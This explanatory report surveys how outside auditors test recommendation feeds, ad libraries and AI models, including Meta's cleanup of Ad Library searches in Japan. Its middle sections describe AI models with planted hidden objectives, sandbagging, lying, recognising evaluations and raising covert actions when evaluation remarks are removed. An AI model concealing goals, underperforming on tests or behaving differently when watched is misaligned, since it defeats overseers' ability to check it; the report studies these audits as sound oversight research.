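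For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned real X users in the US to either the For You or the Following feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid these users to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. X took no part in the study. Some participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed to a file, which they uploaded.

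Among people who had previously used Following, those who switched to For You became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by a small amount, 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

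Switching from For You to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that For You led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched. The algorithm would then still influence their chronological feed through the accounts they had chosen to follow.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause than donated feeds alone. However, the effects appeared among 1,206 people who had opted out of the default feed before the study and who may not be typical. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, so the findings about what the feeds contained come from a small part of the sample. The experiment also tested X as it was in 2023, and the company has since rebuilt its ranking system.

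### Counterfactual bots and the argument about radicalisation

Earlier research on YouTube had a similar problem. Critics feared that its recommendations drew people towards extremism, and audits in which bots or people followed the recommendations found them ideologically biased. But studies of real viewing records found that, on average, people did not watch more radical videos over time. Neither kind of study could show what the same person would have watched without following the recommendations.

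Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed a test for this. They took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of US desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, and gave each history to four bots:

1. All four bots watched the same 60 videos that the real person had watched, so that YouTube would treat them alike.
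2. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three ignored the person's later choices and picked 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one chose at random from the sidebar, and one chose at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers compared how partisan the two sets of videos were.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage.

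These results undercut the inference, common in earlier audits, that the algorithm is to blame when a bot follows recommendations and ends up watching partisan videos. A real person with the same history might have chosen even more partisan videos. The results do not rule out that YouTube's algorithm steered people toward partisan videos in earlier years. The company changed the algorithm in 2019, and nobody outside the company can rebuild the old version to test it.

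Hosseinmardi and colleagues list other limits, including that their bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Their design also treats the person's later viewing as a measure of preference, although earlier recommendations may have helped form it. The X experiment gives some support to this concern, because people kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. The bots can measure what happens when someone lets YouTube choose the next video, but not how years of recommendations change what a person wants.

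### Tracing the published code

When Twitter first released its code in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Messing, writing for CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, soon pointed out that key settings, model weights and data were missing.

Bekavac and Mayer examined a later version of that release, from September 2025. It runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish, so they worked backwards from what users see:

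1. They listed the features that X's public statements described as live or new, such as the use of Grok, X's language model, to label posts.
2. They started at the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each feature.
3. They checked that the published system would actually run each piece of code, and set aside any that it would not.
4. They traced every piece of information a feature uses back to its source, until they found the source or the trail left the release.
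5. They graded each component by how much an outsider can inspect, and recorded each missing piece as a dead end.

A component gets the best grade if the published code contains both its rule and the rule's settings. It gets the second grade if the code shows the rule but X sets the values elsewhere. The third grade is for components where the code requests an answer from an outside service but doesn't show how the service produces it. The worst grade is for components that appear in the code only as a name.

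X's published code shows some of the steps in ranking a post more fully than others. Bekavac and Mayer traced a paying subscriber's reply that X was considering showing to someone who did not follow the subscriber. The rule that the reply must be less than 48 hours old is fully visible. A model called Navi then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, but the release includes neither Navi nor the weights, since all 30 weight settings default to zero. Two further rules each multiply the score by 0.75, one because the post comes from outside the viewer's network and one because it is a reply. Together they cut the score to about 56 per cent of the original, unless X uses different numbers in practice.

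### What the code revealed

The history of the code was most informative about paid accounts. In March 2023 the system multiplied a paying author's score by four for followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 X had removed those boosts, but it still gave the ranking model the author's paid checkmark status as an input. The code doesn't show whether that input raised the author's posts, lowered them or had no effect.

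Grok can also label a post's politics as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label "does not affect the recommendations", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking rule that uses it. But they found code that can log how many posts of each kind a particular user has seen. This logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X turned it on or what X does with any records.

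Another mechanism gives posts that X classifies as "evergreen" extra routes into people's feeds. These routes are also off by default, and the published code does not include the criteria for choosing the posts.

The full inventory has 13 dead ends:

| What is missing | Dead ends | What an auditor cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranking models, and the services or data behind scores for users' interests and reputations | 4 | How X scores posts, and how much a checkmark or a Grok label counts |
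| Grok's prompts and model, label definitions and topic codes | 3 | Why Grok marks a post as spam or low quality, and how often it is wrong |
| The list of evergreen posts, the index of evergreen videos, the source of the gold, grey and legacy verification badges, and the product behind the video carousel | 4 | Who or what gets special treatment, and on what grounds |
| The values of the 30 ranking weights, and the switches for Grok and other features | 2 | Which reactions X rewards, and which features are running |

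In the third step of the method, Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings that only abandoned 2023 code used. One belonged to a filter against posts from "competitor" accounts. Without this step, an auditor could have accused X of using a filter that the published 2025 system never runs.

However, the check covers only the published system, so Bekavac and Mayer cannot tell which parts X had switched on, how often any rule took effect or whether users saw different posts as a result.

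### Newer releases from X

X has since filled some of these gaps, though for a different system. PPC Land (2026) reported that X published a rewritten version of its code in January 2026 and that Musk promised an update every four weeks. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse this version. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the release of 13 August added the ranking weights X actually used, the code for filtering posts and the ranking model Phoenix. It also reported that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like.

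Such numbers soon go out of date. After the 2023 release, an analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University warned that platforms often adjust their weights, and noted that Twitter had already updated its published file once. In X's 2026 releases, the penalty for a post that a user is likely to mark "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in early December, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

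Mick is an X user, not an academic auditor, but the example shows why a study of the feed needs to record which version it tested. Mick also found a new rule that stops posts from earning points for predicted replies if they fish for replies. The public code did not include the last switch for that rule, so Mick could not confirm that X was using it. Outsiders also cannot verify that X runs the code it publishes.

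### Records that would connect the code to its effects

Twitter's own researchers reported in 2022 that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries, so the company had evidence of a rightward tilt before most of the outside studies. The outside tests also found a tilt but could not identify its source. The published code suggests several possible sources, including the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights, paid verification and the evergreen lists, but it cannot show that any of them causes the tilt.

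The same gap affects other findings. 404 Media (2026) reported on a study that found X shows more "ragebait" to people who call themselves Democrats, much as it showed extra toxic content to left-leaning artificial accounts, but the exact reason is unclear.

Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and ran a simulation on posts from the 2024 election. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of reactions to posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46 per cent of reactions to posts linking to high-credibility sites. In the simulation, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to others, and sometimes increased it. Holding posts back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations worked much better. This is a plausible account of how a scoring rule could help misinformation spread, but Li and Gao did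 not have X's production logs, so they showed the effect only in a reconstruction.

To connect a rule with its effects on the real feed, an auditor would need several records from X:

- the settings in force on each date, including any experiments that gave some users different settings
- the candidate posts for a sample of feeds, with the model's predictions and the final order
- Grok's prompts and the labels it stored at the time, since it might label the same post differently if an auditor ran it again
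- logs of which filters and score adjustments affected each post
- the results of rescoring the same posts after changing one input, such as the author's checkmark.

An auditor could then take a feed that a sock-puppet account recorded, see which posts X considered and rejected, and recalculate the order with one rule switched off. EU regulators can already require the largest platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommendation systems. The European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly over the misleading design of its paid checkmark, but that decision did not concern ranking.

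Harpenau and colleagues conclude that outsiders can still run meaningful audits with restricted access, though help from the platform makes the results more precise, easier to generalise and better evidence of cause.

Published code can give outside auditors specific predictions to test. For example, if the 48-hour limit applied in practice, no post older than that should have appeared among the ranked posts in For You. Auditors could also set up matched pairs of accounts, pay for a checkmark on one account in each pair, and compare how many people see similar posts from each. That would show whether paying increases an account's reach, but not whether the ranking model or another part of the system caused the increase.

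## Experiments on how much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

The auditors of Facebook and X relied mostly on the platforms' outputs, and they could strengthen their audits by collecting more. But some failures are too rare for an outsider to find by sampling, and others leave no trace in the outputs.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose an auditor puts n questions to a chatbot and finds no failures. If the chatbot's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

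(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 300 clean tests, then, the auditor can rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent, but nothing lower. If people use the chatbot 10 million times a day, a 1 per cent rate means 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be far smaller, or even zero, but 300 tests cannot show that. The bound falls only in proportion to the number of tests:

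| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures in 10 million daily uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The bound also holds only if the auditor draws test questions at random from the same mix of questions that users ask. If all 300 questions are short and in English, the bound does not apply to long conversations in Welsh, and the chatbot could fail in every one. The tests must also be independent, so 300 rewordings of one question do not count as 300 tests.

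An outside auditor rarely knows the real mix of questions users ask, because the company holds the logs. Many auditors instead deliberately ask difficult or dangerous questions. This is a good way to find failures, and one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. But the failure rate on hard questions is not the rate in daily use.

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 3/n bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system responds to a test as it would to a user.

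### Varying three resources at once

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments on how far an auditor can make up for poor access with more data or computing power. In place of human auditors, they used probes, which are small neural networks that take whatever an auditor could see of a system and estimate what the auditor wants to know.

The researchers trained each probe on examples with known answers, then scored it on new examples. They repeated this with different amounts of access, data and computing power. Access followed their numbered scale, from the final output through the raw scores to the hidden layers. They measured data by the number of queries, and computing power by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the probe. They ran every combination 64 times and looked for combinations that gave equally accurate audits. If a probe with many queries and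 little access does as well as one with few queries and full access, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

They tried this on three tasks:

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe estimates | How differently a model treats two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's real response to a query | Whether a language model's reply is a lie |
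| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | From the prediction to all three hidden layers | From the prediction to all three hidden layers | From the reply text to internal states at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
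| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

(A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse".)

**The fairness gap.** The researchers measured unfairness with the demographic parity gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, A is the person's group, and E is an average. If a model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers wanted models with a wide range of gaps, so they rewarded larger gaps while training some classifiers and penalised them while training others.

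More queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them doesn't need more access. An auditor who can send 5,000 queries for each group doesn't even need a probe, because comparing the two approval rates gives the gap with a standard error of 0.01 or less.

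**Manipulated answers.** In this task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to detect, the researchers picked the most similar input that received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

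Probes given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With full access, the average was therefore roughly 0.69, still far from reliable. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe also had access to the model's internals.

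**Lies.** The researchers took transcripts in which a language model judged whether a statement was true. The model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not these instructions. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

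### Where data can replace access

More data can replace access when the problem is visible in the outputs and the auditor only needs to measure it more precisely, as with the fairness gap. This doesn't work for the manipulation task, where the outputs contain no sign of the problem. "Approve" is a plausible answer to almost any application, so an auditor who collects another thousand such answers still can't tell whether the developer swapped them.

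Lie detection falls in between. On average, thirty times as many transcripts nearly made up for a missing hidden layer, and on the French company Mistral's model they could make up for it fully. Full access added 0.21 to the score on Mistral's model but only 0.08 on Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text. An access rule that regulators calibrated on one model might therefore require too much or too little access for another.

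The lie detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. For one kind, the probes for two models did no better than guessing. Extra training data often made the problem slightly worse, plausibly because the probes learned features specific to the lies in their training data. An auditor looking for deception doesn't know in advance what kind to expect, so 0.67 is a better guide to real audits than 0.99.

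These experiments probably also overstate what an auditor could achieve. The researchers could train on labelled examples of lies and manipulation, which a real auditor would rarely have. And their main charts show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, which they chose using the test data itself. But a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores aren't an upper limit.

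The classifiers had only five inputs each and ran on synthetic data, and the experiments at the scale of commercial language models covered only lies. Goyal and colleagues did not test the effect of giving auditors access to training data, internal documents or logs, or of letting them choose each query based on earlier answers. They therefore present their curves as a method others can apply to further tasks, not as general rates at which access, data and computing power can substitute for one another.

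### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can also test auditors by hiding a fault in a model and asking people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an "auditing game" with four teams. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the model as one trained to exploit biases in reward models while concealing that it did so. (A reward model is a second AI system that scores a language model's answers during training.)

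Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send queries.

This supports giving auditors more access, but four teams are a small sample and only one of them had black-box access. That team also lacked the training data, so we can't tell whether access to the weights or to the data mattered more. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents,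 so the success rates may be higher than on a new model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a different result in a larger experiment, *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or flattering every user. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent investigate each one with different sets of tools and make at most ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

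With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. In one, a helper model wrote many different openings for the target's answers, and the target had to continue from each. In another, the target wrote the user's next message instead of its own. Tools that read or altered the target's internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on some others.

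"Black-box" access here includes writing the start of the model's answer and generating the user's messages, which a public chat window doesn't usually allow. An outside auditor with an ordinary account would be closer to the 35.5 per cent. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Part of the problem was how the agent used its tools. In one case, a tool for reading the model's internals found features related to competitive programming, a clue to the model's hidden habit of faking solutions to coding tests. The agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and missed the habit. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same access. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, but they show that access to internals does little to help an auditor who can't interpret them.

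### Why good test results may not carry over to users

All these methods assume that the auditor is examining the system that users get. Cen and Alur considered this a strength of auditing AI. They argued that people can change their behaviour when watched, but the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI would behave in practice".

The guarantee holds only if neither the company nor the system treats tests differently from ordinary use. Suppose a system recognises 90 per cent of an auditor's tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only a tenth of the tests measure how it treats users, so 300 clean tests provide only as much evidence as about 30. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent, or up to a million failures a day in the earlier example. If the system recognises every test, the results put no upper bound on the rate at which it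 fails users.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for a company that gives auditors a dedicated interface. The company knows which queries come from the auditor and what the auditor will calculate from the answers. It returns its real answers if they meet the legal standard, and otherwise works out a set of answers that does and returns those instead. The auditor sees a pass either way, and further queries only produce more answers from the same interface.

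The researchers cite discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public site during the 2024 European elections, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. These could have come from errors, so they don't prove that either company meant to mislead anyone.

The argument fails if the company cannot recognise the tests. An auditor can use ordinary accounts, copy the way real people write and spread the queries over time. The company can then pass only by behaving well towards everyone whose queries look like the auditor's, which is what the audit is meant to achieve. This gives adversarial auditors an advantage over auditors who arrange their tests with the company. They may lose it when they publish, because the company then knows what they tested. Before the second audit, for instance, the facial analysis companies knew which photographs the auditors had used.

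It also fails if the auditor has records from real users that the company doesn't control, because the auditor can then compare what the company told auditors with what it showed users. The two sources need not match perfectly. Suppose the auditor guesses people's gender from their names and is right 94.2 per cent of the time. In 127 comparisons, about seven mismatches would be normal even for an honest company, so the auditor looks for significantly more than that.

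With that level of accuracy, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues detected manipulation 70 per cent of the time using 127 such comparisons and 750 queries in total. They tested the method on a standard research dataset, not a live platform. They also proved that the auditor must estimate the normal number of mismatches without the company's help. Otherwise, the company can pass off mismatches caused by manipulation as natural noise in its data.

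White-box access to a model's internals makes it harder for a company to fake results, because it has to produce a whole set of consistent activations as well as a plausible answer. But auditors still have to establish that the model they examine is the one that serves users. Similarly, outsiders cannot verify that X runs the code it publishes.

### AI models that recognise tests

A test can mislead auditors even if the company is honest, because AI models sometimes recognise an evaluation and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The models achieved AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors.

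A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent harmful requests to 35 open-weight models. Adding that a grader would assess the response reduced the average share of requests the models complied with from 18.0 to 13.2 per cent. Telling the models that the situation was real had a similar effect, so wording that does not mention assessment can also change the result. Across the study's experiments, a model's skill at spotting tests was mostly a poor guide to how its behaviour changed.

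The size of the problem is therefore uncertain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Whether black-box access is enough

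Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, citing three main kinds of technique that need white-box access. Auditors who can see how each part of a model affects its output can search for harmful inputs far more efficiently than by trial and error. They can also look inside the model for signs of a trait, and train it further to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that its safety training only suppresses.

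One example is a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can test whether a classifier can tell from the model's internals if a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can, the chatbot has nothing to base its pandering on, which is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of replies that show none.

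The later experiments support the claim for audits that try to rule something out. Sampling cannot exclude rare failures, outputs alone gave no sign of the manipulated answers, and the black-box team in the auditing game missed the planted objective. Further training can also reveal what questioning a model and inspecting its internals both miss. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had auditors look for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The auditors misjudged most of the models, even with access to internals. But training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes also improved models that were not deliberately underperforming, so it was better at removing the problem than at identifying which models had it.

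Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes a similar case about models that recognise tests. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove remarks about being in an evaluation. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't run that experiment. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show they don't need it. Apollo conducts such evaluations, so it would benefit from wider access, although that doesn't affect the experimental result.

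Black-box access is enough for some audits, so calling it "insufficient" for all of them goes too far. Black-box experiments were enough to trace a skew in Facebook's ad delivery to the platform's response to images. In the fairness task, access to internals hardly improved the estimates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box tests work whatever the system's internal design and carry less risk of exposing a company's secrets.

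White-box access is not sufficient either. AuditBench's agent did better with well-chosen prompts than with access to the models' internals, and the lie detectors that used internals mostly failed on unfamiliar lies. For now, these tools can give an auditor leads, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden faults.

Casper and colleagues accept that deeper access could cause leaks. They suggest that auditors could run their tools on the company's servers without being able to copy the model, or work at its offices, as embedded evaluators do. They also recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether an auditor who reports no problems spent a month examining the model's internals or asked it 300 questions.

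## Scam advertisements on Facebook: when the company learns what auditors search for

A company that learns where auditors look can mislead them without giving a false answer, by cleaning up that part of its platform and leaving the rest much as it was. Internal documents that Reuters reviewed describe Meta doing this in Japan with the Ad Library, its public archive of advertisements.

### What the Ad Library contains

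Meta launched the Ad Library in 2018. Anyone can search it by keyword or advertiser for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Ad Library Tools*, the library covers every advertisement now running. Meta also keeps political advertisements for seven years, and advertisements shown in the EU for a year after someone last saw them. Researchers can download records of both groups in bulk.

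Facebook personalises its advertising, so a regulator who scrolls through the app sees only the ads Meta's system has picked for that account. A search of Meta's ad library also finds scams aimed at other people, and it is free and takes seconds. Tim Miller, an executive director of the UK's Gambling Commission, pointed out that anyone could search the library for gambling sites outside GamStop, the scheme that lets British gamblers block themselves from betting. He called the results "a window into criminality", as quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Watchdog Flags Meta for Hosting Ads Linked to Illegal Gambling*.

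Campaigners use the library to estimate how many advertisements are scams. In the summer of 2025 the advocacy group Reset Tech searched for advertisements that mentioned Barclays, HSBC or Revolut. It found 2,913 and judged 51.1 per cent of them likely scams, based on red flags such as impossible returns or fake endorsements. Meta objected that the criteria were subjective and that Reset Tech had not confirmed any of the advertisements as scams (Reuters, *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain*, 2026).

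Even if every judgement was correct, the figure describes advertisements that mention three banks, not Facebook advertising in general. Nobody outside Meta has a full list of advertisements from which to draw a random sample. A keyword count can still track the overall trend in scams, but only if the scams that match the keywords rise and fall with the rest.

### The clean-up in Japan

On 31 December 2025, Reuters published *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, an investigation based on four years of internal documents. In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about a flood of obvious scams, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff noticed that the regulators were searching the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scams, and set out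 to do better on the test:

1. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scams in the library.
2. They ran the same searches again and again.
3. They deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Facebook and Instagram.

Staff wrote that the aim was to stop "regulators, investigators and journalists" from finding the offending advertisements. After a few months, their own searches found fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. Those counts cover only what the searches returned, so they do not measure how many scams were still running in Japan.

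A prominent legislator from the ruling party told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing, and Meta's staff cited the interview as a sign that the government had noticed the change. Japan did not make verification compulsory. It is unclear whether the cleaner searches influenced that decision, because the ministry declined to comment and Meta was also running a broader crackdown on scams.

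Meta then added the method to what staff called a "general global playbook", which it used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. For each country, staff compiled a long list of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Managers also proposed removing keyword search from the library, but Meta decided against it because it expected regulators to object.

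Meta also changed the library to show only active advertisements by default, which left out scams it had already caught. Its systems began to repeat their fraud checks on every advertisement that appeared in a new search. An auditor's search can therefore trigger the removal of the scams it finds. Users benefit from that, but the next auditor to search for the same words gets a sample with a smaller share of scams than the platform as a whole.

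### What verification would have cost

Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion. Blocking those who remained unverified could also cost it up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Although staff thought Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks, they described its position as "reactive only", meaning that it would verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, denied that the company had tried to stall regulation and said verification was "not a silver bullet".

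Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers and threatened to fine it $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so Meta complied. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29 per cent in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger falls over a year, including 96 per cent for investment scams, but it was counting particular kinds of scam and had also introduced its own AI system to scan for them.

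Meta's tests also found that when advertisements were blocked in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. A regulator who checked only Taiwan would have seen a real improvement and missed the extra scams elsewhere.

### How far Meta's reply answers the charge

Stone told Reuters that the deletions were not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Stone argued that fewer scams in the library therefore meant fewer scams on the platform.

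When Meta's staff deleted a scam advertisement, it disappeared for users as well as auditors and could no longer cheat anyone. The library's search results were accurate, so this tactic was milder than the faked answers in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' work on manipulated audits. But the library was no longer a fair sample of what was on the platform.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 scams are running and the auditors' keywords reach 100 of them. Meta's staff run the same searches and delete 95:

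| | Before | After 95 deletions among the scams that auditors can find | After 95 deletions spread evenly across all scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams the auditors find | 100 | 5 | About 90 |
| Scams running | 1,000 | 905 | 905 |

The auditors' count falls by 95 per cent, while the true number of scams falls by 9.5 per cent. Auditors who knew that their keywords used to find a tenth of all scams would now estimate that 50 were left, when there are 905. If Meta spread the same number of deletions evenly across all scams, the auditors' count would also fall by roughly 9.5 per cent and would remain a good guide to the true number. Meta would then have to delete about 950 scams, ten times as many, to reduce the count to 5.

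So Stone is right about the direction of the change, but the change is much smaller than it appears in the library. The true number might not fall at all if scammers replace the deleted advertisements with new ones that use different words.

Reuters did not report how many scams were running in Japan before and after, so the size of the gap there is unknown. The documents are strong evidence of what staff intended but much weaker evidence of how much they distorted what auditors saw. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, had no doubt about the effect and called the practice "regulatory theater".

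Stone also said that users' reports of scams had halved in a year. This is better evidence of progress than a keyword search that finds no scams, because staff cannot produce it just by deleting the ads that regulators are likely to find. However, only Meta holds the reports, and their number could also fall because people give up reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about scammers' messages, according to Reuters' earlier investigation, *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (November 2025).

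### Missing advertisements in Austria

Researchers in Austria encountered gaps in the library. KommAustria, Austria's Digital Services Act regulator, commissioned an outside institute to study scams on Facebook and Instagram. For *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms*, Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell (2025) searched the library for phrases typical of eight kinds of scam and removed the advertisements that clearly came from legitimate companies. They found about 634,000 "fraudulent or problematic" advertisements that had run between September and November 2025. Meta had already removed 62.4 per cent of them.

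About 71 per cent of the total was for online gambling, and the researchers acknowledge that not everything they counted was clearly criminal. But they regard the total as a lower bound, because their method misses scams that don't use the usual phrases.

In one case, the researchers searched for "Ella Weber", the name of an online shop of a kind that typically poses as a local family business. Their first search, through Meta's bulk data service, returned almost 2,300 advertisements, but a later search by hand returned none. A difference between the two tools might explain the gap. But EU law requires Meta to keep a public record of each advertisement for at least a year, and the researchers questioned whether it was fully complying. Stone's defence doesn't resolve this, because the record should remain even if the advertisement is deleted.

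Other advertisements were in the library but did not appear when the researchers searched for their text. One, which claimed that the businessman René Benko had admitted "where the money really went", appeared only when they searched for the advertiser's name. The researchers dropped several celebrities from their keyword list because searches for them returned nothing, although they knew that such advertisements existed. They thought this resembled the practices Reuters had described, but could not tell from outside whether the cause was a technical fault or a deliberate restriction.

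### Tests that are harder to anticipate

Auditors can collect advertisements without searching for scam keywords. For *The Scam Ad Machine* (2026), Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues at the security company Gen collected 14.57 million advertisements with English text from the library's EU and UK records over 23 days, then checked where the links led. They classified 30.99 per cent as pointing to scams, phishing or malware. Deleting the results of popular scam searches would affect a collection this broad much less than it would affect a keyword search.

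Although scams made up 31 per cent of the advertisements, by Gen's own figures they received only about 304 million of the 10.76 billion impressions, or under 3 per cent. Scammers seem to run huge numbers of advertisements that each reach few people, which fits Meta's argument that its systems limit their spread. Gen sells protection against scams, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure. It also depended on Meta to supply complete records.

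An auditor can also submit a suspicious advertisement and see if Meta accepts it. A Reuters reporter wrote one that promised returns of 10 per cent a week and tried to run it in Britain and Australia without declaring that it was for a financial service. Meta approved it in Britain, where the company faced no fine for running paid scams. In Australia, where fines can reach A$50 million, Meta blocked it and asked the advertiser for proof of a licence. One advertisement per country is too few to establish a failure rate, but the result did not depend on what the library contained.

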